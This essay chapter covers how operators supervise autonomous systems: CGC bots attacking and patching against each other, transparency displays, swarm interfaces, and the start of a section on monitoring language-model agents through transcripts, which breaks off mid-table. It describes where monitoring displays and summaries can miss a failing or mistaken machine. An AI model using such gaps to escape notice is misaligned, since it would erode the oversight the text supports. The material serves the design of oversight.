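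Some answers were slow even with the data available. At 9.29 a.m., during round 4, a referee noted that every team had at least one successful proof. Nearly an hour later, the referees corrected this to round 5. Confirming the final ranking took much longer. A separate verification team disagreed with the official results for third and fourth place, then found errors in its own software, and did not finish until late on 6 August, two days after the contest. That delay was acceptable for awarding a prize, but an operator would have needed a rougher answer much sooner.

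Walker's position was closest to a commander's. Walker had to decide whether to allow a reboot, which meant knowing whether the fault lay in DARPA's equipment, what the rules permitted, and whether the rivals would accept an exception. A picture of Mayhem's code running would not have helped with any of these questions.

### The table Dave Aitel wanted

A year later, despite the praise for the pictures of running programs, Aitel still wanted a simple table of attacks. In a follow-up message, Aitel said it should list the flaws each system exploited and in which round, alongside all the flaws available to find. Aitel had already asked, in an exchange reproduced in Manouchehri's *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), whether the final score was "essentially noise" for judging how good the systems were at finding bugs. fuzyll's result suggests that the score was at least a poor guide. In the discussion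 that Wiens joined, Nighswander counted 15 services exploited by Mechanical Phish and 11 by Mayhem, yet Mayhem finished more than 15,000 points ahead.

Wiens replied with a screenshot from TraceAPI showing every team's proofs and apologised for the format. Any score other than 1 marked a success. Chris Eagle, one of the referees, pointed to the public archive. Aitel found useful data there but thought it was hard to dig through, and still could not tell which bug in a service a system had exploited.

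Each system received a copy of the traffic, including its rivals' attacks, and Wiens confirmed that a system could replay an attack it had seen. Aitel worried that this mixed up what the systems had found with what they had copied. A table could partly separate the two by listing when each system first received an attack on a service and when it first launched its own.

The detailed views were better for reconstructing how a fight unfolded. Wiens describes one that lasted several rounds. One system stole secret data from another by running its own instructions in the victim's memory. The defender patched the service to prevent that. The attacker then rebuilt its attack out of pieces of the service's own code, but the new version openly contained the address of the secret data, and the defender installed a filter that blocked it. All this took less time than a very good human attacker would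 have needed for the first exploit. Wiens did not know why either system had acted as it did, although the exchange looked like two opponents thinking about each other. Some teams could not explain their own systems' behaviour after the contest, because logs were missing or they could not tell which component had started an action.

### How far one contest can go

Mayhem shows that a system can score well even when it isn't working. The same can happen outside contests. If a program defending a network overnight fails at midnight and no attacker comes, the payroll will still run and every computer will still look clean at six. Operators watching a display that shows only the network's health couldn't tell that the program had failed. The display also needs to show whether the program is making progress, which Team Atlanta's heartbeats did not.

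The final provides much weaker evidence about which display an operator should have. The show was made for an audience, so criticizing it for being hours late would be unfair. The teams were not fully operators, because they could not stop or redirect their systems. Even if ForAllSecure had noticed the problem in round 40, the same rules on reboots would have applied. A reboot might not have improved Mayhem's result anyway, since Mayhem won without one.

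The contest also can't show how long the failure went unnoticed. Nighswander dates the first decline to around round 30. Mayhem last outscored an idle system in round 37, at about 12.25 p.m., almost three hours before the team's question. But several working systems were scoring close to the idle level by then, so the scores alone do not prove that Mayhem was already failing badly.

Researchers could answer some of this by using the surviving data to replay rounds 30 to 70 to people who don't know the story. Half would see the original scoreboard, and the other half would see a scoreboard with counts of accepted and rejected submissions. Every few rounds, the researchers would ask them which systems were in trouble. The test would need to include other failures too, because a display designed around Mayhem's failure would probably help people spot that one.

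## Showing what a machine intends and why

A running count of rejected submissions would have shown that Mayhem was failing, but not what it was trying to do. Suppose a driverless supply truck turns off its planned route, and its symbol leaves the line on the operator's map. The operator should stop the truck if its position sensor is faulty, leave it alone if it is going around a fallen tree and about to rejoin the road, and check the new route if the software has picked one because a bridge ahead is closed.

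More position reports would eventually separate these cases, but at 50 kilometres an hour the truck travels more than 800 metres in each minute the operator waits. An accurate note beside the symbol, such as "bridge closed, taking quarry road, nine minutes late", would immediately show which case applies.

### Plans, reasons and outcomes

The best-known scheme for deciding what to show operators comes from Jessie Chen's group at the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness into three kinds of information about the machine. Level 1 is its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is what the machine predicts will happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain the prediction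 is.

For the truck, level 1 is the left turn and the new route along the quarry road. Level 2 is that the bridge is closed and the only other road is too steep for the load. Level 3 is a delay of five to twenty minutes. The range is wide because nobody has reported on the quarry road since morning.

Endsley's levels build on each other, but Chen and colleagues think a display can sometimes omit one. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. That seems sensible, but *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, reports that nobody had tested the idea three years later.

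Displays can also convey this information graphically. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which a vehicle's icon grows if it can reach the target sooner and fades if it lacks the right equipment, so an operator can see at a glance why the program passed over the nearest vehicle. Uncertainty is harder to show. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but the same rise expressed as odds, from 19 to 1 up to 99 to 1, looks much larger. Chen and colleagues suggest showing ranges instead of bare probabilities. They also recommend describing military outcomes as chances of success, because people take bigger risks when the same odds are presented as losses. This bias also means that a designer can change an operator's decision through wording alone.

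Showing what a machine intends and why is meant to help people accept its good decisions and reject its bad ones. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If a display reveals that a machine is unreliable, people should trust it less.

### What a display cannot supply

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) derives the display from the work that people and robots do together. It sets three requirements. Observability means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge available to the other. Predictability means that each acts in ways the other can rely on when planning, and directability means that each can influence the other. All three apply in both directions, so when the operator closes a road, the truck's software also needs to receive that information.

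Chen's levels concern only what a display shows a person about a machine. A truck could display its plans, reasons and predictions clearly and still have no working stop command, which would make it transparent but not directable. A machine may also be predictable without a display. If the truck always halts at a blocked road and waits for instructions, the operator knows what it will do next without any explanation.

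Johnson and colleagues want enough of each quality to support the joint work, and warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Their method is a table that lists every task, how well each party can do it alone, and how the others could help. If the truck recognises fallen trees most of the time and a person could recognise the rest from a photograph, the display only needs to offer the camera image when the truck meets an obstacle. This is a more practical way to choose what to display than trying to fill in all three of Chen's levels, but designers must know in advance where the machine is weak.

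### What operators did with the reasons

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that did most to support Chen's model. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and a program recommended a Plan A and a second-best Plan B for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. Plan A was the wrong choice in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

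The simplest display gave only the basic plan. Another added the program's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic with wedges for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also marked what was uncertain, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara reports how often participants accepted Plan A when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Combining those rates with the five right and three wrong recommendations gives the average number of correct decisions per eight missions:

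| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Accepting Plan A every time would have produced five correct decisions, and participants with the simplest display did little better. Showing the machine's reasons helped participants with both right and wrong advice. Showing its uncertainty as well made no reliable difference when the advice was right but helped them reject wrong advice. Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and reported no heavier workload.

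The task suited explanations unusually well because participants could compare the program's reasons with other evidence. Before each mission, they received four messages, two of them relevant. If the program's reasons ignored something in a message, participants had good grounds for choosing Plan B. An operator who knows only what the program supplies has much less to check its reasons against.

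The program also waited while people thought, so they were approving its actions rather than supervising it as it ran. An explanation that takes time to read may do no harm in an approval task, but the delay can matter when someone has to decide whether to stop a program that is already running.

### Where more information did nothing, or did harm

Bhaskara found five studies that had compared levels of transparency, and the other four were less encouraging. In one, participants guided a convoy while a program recommended route changes. When the program gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When the display also showed when that information had been reported, most of the benefit disappeared. By contrast, traders on 6 May 2010 might well have benefited from seeing the age of each price. This may be because traders know what a stale price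 means, while the convoy's operators had no clear rule for what to do about an hour-old report of fog.

In a route-planning experiment, participants whose display included reasons spent longer at each checkpoint and used less fuel than those with the basic display. But participants who also saw forecasts of fuel use burned more fuel than those who saw the reasons alone. In another experiment, researchers paused a simulation to ask participants about a robot's state, its reasoning and the likely results of its actions. Participants answered the questions about reasoning and results better when the display included predicted outcomes. When it also showed uncertainty, the improvement was no longer reliable, the opposite of what Mercado's result would suggest.

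Later reviews have not resolved the inconsistency. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* found mostly better awareness with transparency, with some mixed results that depended on display design and measurement method. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves performance on average, but it also didn't show that transparency has no effect. If a sentence about fog helps in one task and a time stamp hurts in another, the average of the two effects is of limited use to someone designing a different display.

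*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports experiments with a simplified task in which people had to prevent ships from colliding. People followed the decision aid more and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it used. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. An explanation given before a shift also takes no time during it.

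In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting people choose how much the display showed, a possible way to avoid overloading them, made them no more accurate than a fixed setting. The first experiment used 73 students and 150 missions, enough to detect a fairly small effect of a fuller display. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, though they had expected it to help most when there was none. People seem to use such information mainly to judge a proposed action, so an operator may get little from a stream of background facts without one.

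### Agents that keep a list of intentions

All of these displays depend on extracting a machine's plans and reasons. In the experiments, researchers could write these into the task, but a real program has to generate them while it runs, which is easiest if its programmers built it around explicit goals.

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a long-established way to show what a machine intends and why. Its beliefs are stored statements about the world, such as "the engine works". Its desires are things it should bring about, and its intentions are the desires it is currently acting on. Programmers also write a library of plans, each specifying an event to respond to, the conditions under which the plan applies, and the steps to take. Because all of these have names, a display can list them.

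Even so, an agent of this kind may not show whether a task succeeded or failed, which is what an operator most wants to know. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) started from a BDI language in which the agent deleted an intention once it had finished or failed, so an operator would have seen the task vanish in either case. Archibald and colleagues gave every task an identifier and one of four states: pending, active, success or failure.

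They also added an estimate of progress. Before the agent runs, a computer lists every sequence of steps the agent could follow. Suppose a task has a plan with two actions. The task, the plan and the actions make four items, so an agent that has reached the first action is at item three of four and reports 75%. If that action fails and the agent switches to a plan with three actions, it is at item two of five and reports 40%. An operator who saw this drop would know that something had gone wrong and that the agent was trying another way.

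But the estimate counts steps rather than time. If the first action is a ten-second take-off and the second is a two-hour flight, the display will show 75% when almost all the work remains. Recording how long each action usually takes would fix this, at least for familiar jobs.

For urgent events, the designers write rules that create a new task whenever the agent acquires a particular belief. In the paper's example, a drone that retrieves objects has an engine fault, lands and parks itself. Its belief that it has parked triggers a task to send its coordinates to a person. These alerts can help only if people look at them. In *Show Me What’s Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), novices supervising several robots were more likely to look at alerts that the interface showed explicitly.

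Archibald and colleagues used software to check all 44 states the example drone could reach, and proved that the reports of success and failure matched what happened inside the agent. They did not test the reports on people. Such a proof also cannot establish that the agent's beliefs are true. A drone with a faulty sensor could believe it had parked while it was still rolling down a hill, and its display would have the same fault as the valve light at Three Mile Island.

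*A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems* (Evertsz and Thangarajah, 2020) tested a display built from explicit goals. Sixteen people with a computer science background each played one of four marines guarding a messenger in the video game StarCraft, with software controlling the other three. Half of them had a diagram of the team's current plan, which the computer filled in with names and positions during the game. When an enemy attacked from the east, participants were supposed to leave the fight to a nearer marine and cover the gap to the north-west. Seven of the eight participants with the diagram stayed out of the fight, compared with two of the eight without it. Seven of those with the diagram then covered the gap, and nobody in the other group did.

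The size of the difference isn't surprising, because the diagram contained instructions that the second group never received. That group said afterwards that they remembered their orders to defend the west side but assumed the surprise attack had made those orders obsolete. Seeing the diagram during the attack probably reassured the first group that the plan was still current. This helped because the plan was good, but the same reassurance about a bad plan might have kept seven people in the wrong place.

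### Learned controllers

Many newer systems have no list of goals to display. A typical learned controller is a neural network that takes in numbers describing the situation and produces a score for each possible action. The system carries out the action with the highest score, then repeats the calculation with new numbers. Training has adjusted the network so that its choices tend to earn a high reward, but nobody has written "protect the payroll" or "isolate computer four next" into it. The system may look like it is following a plan even if the network doesn't store one.

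A display can still show the scores. On the night shift, it could show that disconnecting computer nine scored far above leaving it alone. The operator would then know how strongly the program favoured the action, but not why. Engineers with a good simulator can also run the controller forward to show what it would probably do next, which supplies part of Chen's third level without the second.

Another approach is to summarise a controller's behavior before anyone has to supervise it. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, runs a controller in simulation and saves short clips of the moments when its choice mattered most. It measures importance as the difference between the best and worst scores available:

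importance = highest action score − lowest action score

If a network defender scores its options as −2 for disconnecting a machine, −35 for setting up a decoy and −40 for doing nothing, the importance is the gap between the best and worst scores, 38, and that moment belongs in the summary. If the scores a minute later are all between −3 and −4, the importance is at most 1, and the method skips that moment. In tests with programs that played Pac-Man, people who watched clips chosen this way were better than people who watched ordinary clips at judging which program was more capable. Tobias Huber and colleagues later added heat maps of the parts of the screen that had influenced the program, but these mostly brought no significant improvement.

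Summaries of this kind could help a commander decide whether to put a program on a network. But they have a serious weakness for defence, because the program's own scores determine which moments count as important. If the program fails to recognise an intruder, it will probably score all its options about the same, and the summary will leave out the program's worst mistake. An engineer could add clips chosen in other ways, such as clips of every real intrusion in the simulation. The tests with people used games, so it is not yet known whether operators of autonomous cyber defences would learn as much from such clips.

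Engineers can also train a simpler program, such as a short list of rules, to imitate the network, and then display the rules. If the network makes a thousand choices a second, an imitation that matches it 95% of the time would still give the wrong account of about 50 choices every second, and those are likely to include the unusual cases.

### When an explanation persuades too well

If explanations improve supervision, they should help people catch a machine's mistakes. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested this with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions. In each one, a program recommended one of two unmanned vehicles, and the student had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The program was right 75% of the time. The simpler display showed how much weight the program gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery.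 The fuller display also showed the program's calculations, including the effects of conditions such as rain.

Students with the fuller display accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the program more. But they rejected wrong advice no more often than before, although the evidence was on the screen. When the program had overlooked the rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but was missing from the program's calculation. The faster decisions may mean that the display was easier to read, or that some students saw a detailed calculation and didn't check it.

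A persuasive explanation can raise an operator's score without making the operator a better judge. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. With a plain display, the operator accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, making 75 correct decisions. With a persuasive explanation, the operator agrees more readily, accepting 69 of the right ones but rejecting only 10 of the wrong ones. The operator now makes 79 correct decisions, but accepts 15 wrong recommendations instead of 10.

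Psychologists separate the ability to tell right from wrong from the tendency to agree. They measure the ability with a number called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. In the example, d′ goes from 1.10 to 1.15, so the explanation has barely improved the operator's judgement and has mostly made the operator more likely to accept recommendations. The operator wrongly rejects nine fewer recommendations and wrongly accepts five more, so the explanation does net harm if a wrong acceptance is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. It would be here, since a wrong acceptance erases disks and a wrong rejection causes a few minutes' delay.

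The students did somewhat better than this imaginary operator. Their d′ clearly rose because they accepted more right advice but no more wrong advice, although they also became more inclined to agree. The paper also cites less reassuring results. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, people with more transparent displays became worse at rejecting wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment led by Gegoff, a fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the program was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. This fits Bainbridge's point that people stop checking a machine that rarely fails.

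Signalling when the program's advice was doubtful, an obvious remedy, brought the students no net benefit. Half of them also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that this meant 90% or 60%. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. Pilots in an earlier experiment on aircraft icing had benefited from such labels, but low-confidence advice there was right only 25% of the time, so doing the opposite was a good strategy.

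Studies of experts, in tasks more realistic than those given to students in a laboratory, have generally supported transparency. In one of these, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ship navigators assessed an automatic collision-avoidance system. Experts are more likely to notice when a reason the system gives is wrong, because they know the sea or the network independently of the display.

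A display can give operators some of that independence by putting evidence from another source beside the program's reason. If the program disconnects computer nine because of traffic to an unfamiliar address, the screen could show a separate sensor's record of the traffic. An operator who finds no such traffic then has a reason to doubt the program. To test whether this works, the commander would have to plant wrong recommendations in exercises and count how many the operators reject, because ordinary shifts would not provide enough wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, an operator who accepts everything will be right 99.9% of the time.

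## Showing many machines on one screen

An operator who supervises one network program may have time to check its reasons against a separate sensor, but an operator with fifty drones can't do that for each one and has to decide which to look at and for how long.

### How many machines one person can serve

A machine's neglect time is how long it does well without attention. Its interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it, including working out what is going on. Researchers call the number of machines that one person can serve in turn the fan-out:

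fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone does well alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help. After helping the first drone, the operator can help five others before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is 50 ÷ 10 + 1, or 6. A better display can raise the fan-out by helping the operator grasp each drone's situation faster. If it cuts the interaction time from 10 seconds to 5, the operator can handle 11 drones.

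*FleetScape* (2026) used a version of this formula to plan an experiment with a mixed-reality table for supervising drones on inspection flights. In pilot studies, each drone needed a person about every 263 seconds, to launch it after charging, change its route, or fly it by hand after a collision warning or a loss of GPS. Flying a drone by hand took about 33 seconds, plus 5 seconds to understand the situation. If every interruption took about 38 seconds, one person could look after about seven drones. The experiment used fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

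Experiments suggest that the limit depends heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier simulated search by Olsen and Wood, in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. It also reports that some tasks have no such plateau.

The formula assumes that machines need help one after another. If all six drones in the example need help at once, the last one waits 50 seconds. Ordinary variation also causes delays. If the times vary randomly around the same averages (following the exponential distribution, a common assumption in queueing theory), a drone waits about 14 seconds on average for the operator, and about two of the six are out of action at any moment. The operator is still idle almost a fifth of the time.

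A low average workload can therefore be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much remote help a single robot needed while learning to handle objects, then estimated the load on one operator with ten robots. In a task with test tubes, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten robots would occupy the operator about 31% of the time. The paper warns that this average puts no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If the robots needed help at independent times, the operator would already be busy with another robot for about a quarter of the calls. The paper proposes staggering the robots' schedules and pausing any robot that is waiting for help, but it did not test either measure. Pausing works for a robot at a workbench but may not help a drone that is about to hit a wall.

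Machines in the same place also tend to fail together, because a gust of wind or a radio fault affects them all. The number of machines can therefore change suddenly. One hypothesis in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) is that workload stays high after a swarm shrinks. If so, an operator who has just lost half the drones would not immediately have attention to spare for the rest.

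### Drawing every drone or drawing the group

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate among themselves and that people direct as a group. A display can show every machine or only what the group is doing. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of display using four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group searched part of a city for the best of several sites, moved there once enough drones favoured it, and then chose again. The operator could build support for a site, tell a group to ignore it, or order a move once 30% of the group's drones supported it.

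One display showed all 800 drones as coloured marks. The other showed each group as a box divided into quarters, one each for drones that were undecided, in favour of a site, committed to it or moving. A quarter became brighter as more drones entered that state. Both displays had pop-up windows with exact figures. Twenty-eight people used each display, and about once a minute the researchers asked them a question based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

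| Average result | Every drone shown | Group state shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the present state | 59% | 92% |
| Correct answers about what it meant | 72% | 88% |
| Correct answers about what came next | 65% | 90% |
| Decisions that chose the best site | 75% | 88% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

In simulations without an operator, the drones chose the best site about 74% of the time. Compared with that baseline, people who could see every drone sped up the decisions but hardly improved accuracy, while people with the group display improved both.

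The comparison combined two separate experiments, so the differences in results may not be due to the displays alone. Participants used the individual display at Oregon State University and the group display at Vanderbilt University, with different software and screens. Those with the group display reported more mental demand, and their screens were more cluttered, mostly because of the pop-up windows. Roundtree and colleagues judged the usability results inconclusive.

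The task also favoured a group display, since nobody had to look after a particular drone. In an earlier experiment that Roundtree and colleagues cite, people who had to steer a swarm to a goal and avoid hazards did worse with displays of the whole group than with displays of individual members. In another, showing people with delayed data where each member would be in 20 seconds let them perform as well as people without a delay.

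### How an average hides one dangerous drone

Suppose fifty drones are filming a festival and must stay at least 30 metres from the crowd. Forty-nine are 100 metres away and one is 2 metres away. Their average distance is (49 × 100 + 2) ÷ 50, or about 98 metres, so a display that shows the average looks safe. If the closest drone then loses contact and the software leaves it out of the calculation, the average rises to 100 metres.

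A map that shows only the group's centre can also hide a single stray drone. If one drone in a group of fifty flies a kilometre off course, the centre moves by only 20 metres. In a box like the one Roundtree and colleagues tested, where the brightness of each quarter shows its share of the group, one drone in 200 changes that share by half a percentage point, and nobody would notice the difference in brightness.

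A minor version of this problem occurred in the experiment. When a group moved, a few drones sometimes got lost and kept visiting a site the operator had told the group to ignore. That may have confused people, so Roundtree and colleagues suggest hiding lost drones after a while and reporting support for the site as zero. This is sensible when the only aim is to choose a site, but an operator with real drones over a city would most need to find the lost ones.

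### Comparing what robots believe

Some robots plan their own work without a central computer assigning it. Each robot has information about the whole team, including the other robots' batteries and radio links. It uses this to work out the best plan for the team, then carries out its own part. The robots cooperate without further communication if their information matches, but if it differs, two robots may do the same job, or neither may do it.

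To find such a mismatch, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used to open three or four windows of text for each robot, sometimes recruit a colleague to watch each one, and shout out what they saw. Bae, Rossi and colleagues (2020) built a tool called MOSAIC Viewer with these engineers and describe it in *A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems' Worldviews*.

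The tool takes one fact at a time, such as battery level, and compares what each robot reports about itself with the information every other robot has about it. With ten robots, that makes 90 comparisons for each fact. The screen stacks the matching values into a small pile and draws only the differences in full. If robot 2 reports a half-empty battery but the data on robots 7 and 8 shows it as full, two coloured squares appear in robot 2's column. A larger pattern can reveal the cause. For example, when half the team disagrees with the other half, the radio network has probably split in two, which the operator can check on a linked map of the connections.

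Twelve of the laboratory's roboticists tried the tool on three simulated situations with ten robots. In one, the robots agreed; in another, a single robot was cut off; and in the third, the network had split. Participants generally found the tool easier and faster than their usual methods, but the study did not time them with those methods. Two misread an empty symbol beside the base station as a failure, although the station did not have to do that task. Ten participants wanted to know why the software had assigned the work as it did, which is the kind of question that displays of a single machine's reasons are meant to answer.

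At first, eight of the twelve people checked the summary of differences against the detailed data. By the third situation nobody did, because they had learned to trust the summary. Skipping the check saves time when the summary is correct, but they could rely on a wrong summary without noticing.

The tool assumes that each robot's data about its own state is the most accurate. If one robot had a faulty battery gauge, nine others with correct estimates would look mistaken. If those nine had accepted the faulty reading, the tool would show no error. The display also gets crowded quickly, since 200 robots would need 39,800 comparisons for each fact. Bae and colleagues expect that swarms of hundreds will need a different approach, partly because robots in such swarms rarely track the whole group.

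### A game-like screen for underground robots

The same laboratory's team entered the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, in which robots explored tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces to find hidden objects. Only one person could direct a team's robots during a run. In *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022) describe the screen they designed for that person. It borrows ideas from strategy games such as *Age of Empires* and *StarCraft*, in which players constantly switch between managing a whole army and rescuing a single unit.

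The screen had three columns, showing the robots' condition, their next tasks and a three-dimensional map. Each robot had more than 30 sensors and status reports, so the software chose the most urgent problem and displayed it as a colour and a few words. A robot that had fallen over or had a low battery flashed red. One click moved the map to that robot, and another returned the operator to the overview. An assistant called Copilot planned about 60 preparation tasks for four robots and carried out many of them automatically.

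The team used the system in the final with four to six robots. In one preliminary run, the team sent six robots into the course in 5 minutes 31 seconds. In an earlier round, with the old screen and no Copilot, each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes on average, so sending in six would have taken longer than the whole 30-minute mission. The improvement is large, but the team changed the screen, the assistant and its working methods at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the screen contributed.

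During the final prize run, the operator sometimes went back to the old software when robots behaved unexpectedly, because the new screen left out a map of the dangers each robot perceived around it. Kaufmann and colleagues tested up to 11 robots at once outside the contest. They preferred six in the final mainly because more would have strained the radio links, and they left a structured study of the operator's workload for later.

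### One person and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme ran swarms of small drones and ground vehicles in mock towns on US Army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's last exercise, in November 2021, and answers the question in its title with "Yes!" The team called the person in charge of the robots the swarm commander, but that person did an operator's job.

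The operator could not see the vehicles directly and instead viewed a model of the town through a virtual-reality headset. Vehicles working on the same task had the same colour. Pointing at one brought up its battery level, radio contact, equipment and current task. The operator could choose a building and order the swarm to survey it, and software would pick suitable vehicles nearby. Much of the mission followed a prepared plan, which the operator started in stages.

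The swarm could be much larger than the fan-out formula suggests, mainly because the operator could give orders to groups. The operator once issued a single order meant for nearly sixty vehicles. If it took a minute to prepare, the operator spent about one second per vehicle.

Two operators took turns, wearing sensors for heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, software estimated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were overload. In an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says that high workload typically lasted three to five minutes and that the operators never felt they couldn't continue.

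These estimates are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model of a different job for visual workload, which one operator considered the largest part of the load. The noise meter broke down in every shift, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values from a plausible range. Stress also seems to have raised some estimates.

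On the day the team performed for visitors, its swarm had 91 real vehicles, and the team used 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The operator later reached a total of 103 different vehicles, after the team added 30 simulated ones.

That day also gives the best evidence about what a swarm display should show. Seven minutes after the start, workload peaked at 70 while the operator was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked above the launch area, and whether others were returning because they had finished or because the mock enemy had knocked them out. The longest overload, 3 minutes 35 seconds, came while the operator was trying to count the vehicles that were still active and those that needed new batteries. Preparing orders raised the workload too, but much of the strain came from basic questions about the swarm's condition. The operator might have been able to answer them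 at a glance if the display had shown running totals of vehicles that were working, blocked, knocked out and low on power.

The next day, the wind gusted to 28 miles an hour, and the radio network kept failing for the first hour and a half. Each time the network restarted, the team had to restart every vehicle. Then the display software crashed. When the operator finally ordered a test flight with two drones, the order did not appear on the display, and the operator fixed the fault on the spot. Both operators could do this because they had helped to develop the system, but an ordinary soldier probably could not.

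The person running the swarm had help from others, who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and looked after the communications. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five roles, including separate ones for commanding the swarm, operating it and looking after its health. Adams and colleagues make a good case that one expert with a support crew can direct about a hundred vehicles, real and simulated, but their workload estimates cannot show how often that person would miss a single vehicle doing something dangerous.

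### Alerts, outliers and zooming

Alerts can draw an operator's attention to one faulty machine, but false alarms increase with the number of machines. Suppose software checks each of 100 drones once a minute and wrongly raises an alert in 1% of checks. That makes 60 false alerts an hour, which take up ten minutes of the operator's time at ten seconds each. If two drones develop real faults and the software catches both, only 2 of the 62 alerts are real, and the operator will soon be tempted to dismiss them all. A stricter rule for raising alerts might reduce the false ones to six but miss one of the two faults.

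The 2018 review *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* notes that alerts and frequent switching between tasks add to an operator's workload. Software can reduce the number of alerts by grouping those with a common cause. During the radio failures at OFFSET, one message reporting that the network had lost 90 vehicles would have been far more useful than 90 separate messages.

Making alerts quicker to check also helps. In the Subterranean Challenge, the operator had to confirm possible finds because the image-recognition software made mistakes. Checking each report took about 90 seconds with the old system, and the new one aimed for 15. This let the team lower the software's threshold for reporting a find and review nearly six times as many reports in the same total time. The operator saw more false finds, but the robots were less likely to pass a real one without reporting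 it. This only works if people can still judge accurately in 15 seconds.

An outlier display shows the machines that differ most from the rest. At the festival, it would put "drone 31: 2 metres" beside the average. It should also show how many drones have stopped reporting, because a silent drone has no value to compare. An outlier may differ for a good reason and pose no danger, like a drone sent to film the stage from above or the base station that confused two of the roboticists. And if all fifty drones have the same wrong map, none is an outlier. The display therefore needs fixed limits, such as the 30 metres, as well as comparisons within the group.

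Zooming lets the operator keep the simple group picture and open the details of one machine when necessary. It is a poor way to search for faults, because checking 100 drones at ten seconds each takes nearly 17 minutes, and some of OFFSET's drones had to land for new batteries after ten minutes. The operator also needs some view of the other 99 while looking at one. Zooming works best after an alert or an outlier display has singled out a drone, so it can't be relied on to find a fault that neither one shows.

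Operators will inevitably miss some problems, so a machine's behaviour when nobody responds matters. The drone at the festival could stop and climb as soon as it came within 30 metres of the crowd, then alert the operator. A false alarm would ruin a few seconds of film, but a busy operator would no longer be the crowd's only protection. The drone would still need a working distance sensor, preferably separate from the one that guides it.

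## Following language-model agents through their records

The drone at the festival has one limit that a separate sensor can check. A language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through software tools, is harder to monitor with a single measurement. Within a minute it may search a disk, rewrite a file and request help from another agent. Its operator relies mostly on the agent transcript, the ordered record of its inputs, outputs and tool calls.

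### One run in four forms

Few people can read an execution trace, which lists processor instructions, but an agent's transcript consists largely of ordinary sentences. Readers can therefore easily forget that its parts come from different sources. The model writes the messages and the tool calls, which are requests to run a command or open a web page. The software around the model runs each tool and adds the result. Agents may also exchange messages with other agents, and their changes to files persist even if the transcript doesn't record them.

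Suppose computer nine is short of disk space, and the operator on the night shift gives the job to an agent. A shortened transcript might look like this:

| Time (a.m.) | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2.14.00 | Instruction | Free 20 GB on computer nine before the payroll runs at six. Keep all payroll data. |
| 2.14.07 | Tool call | List the largest folders |
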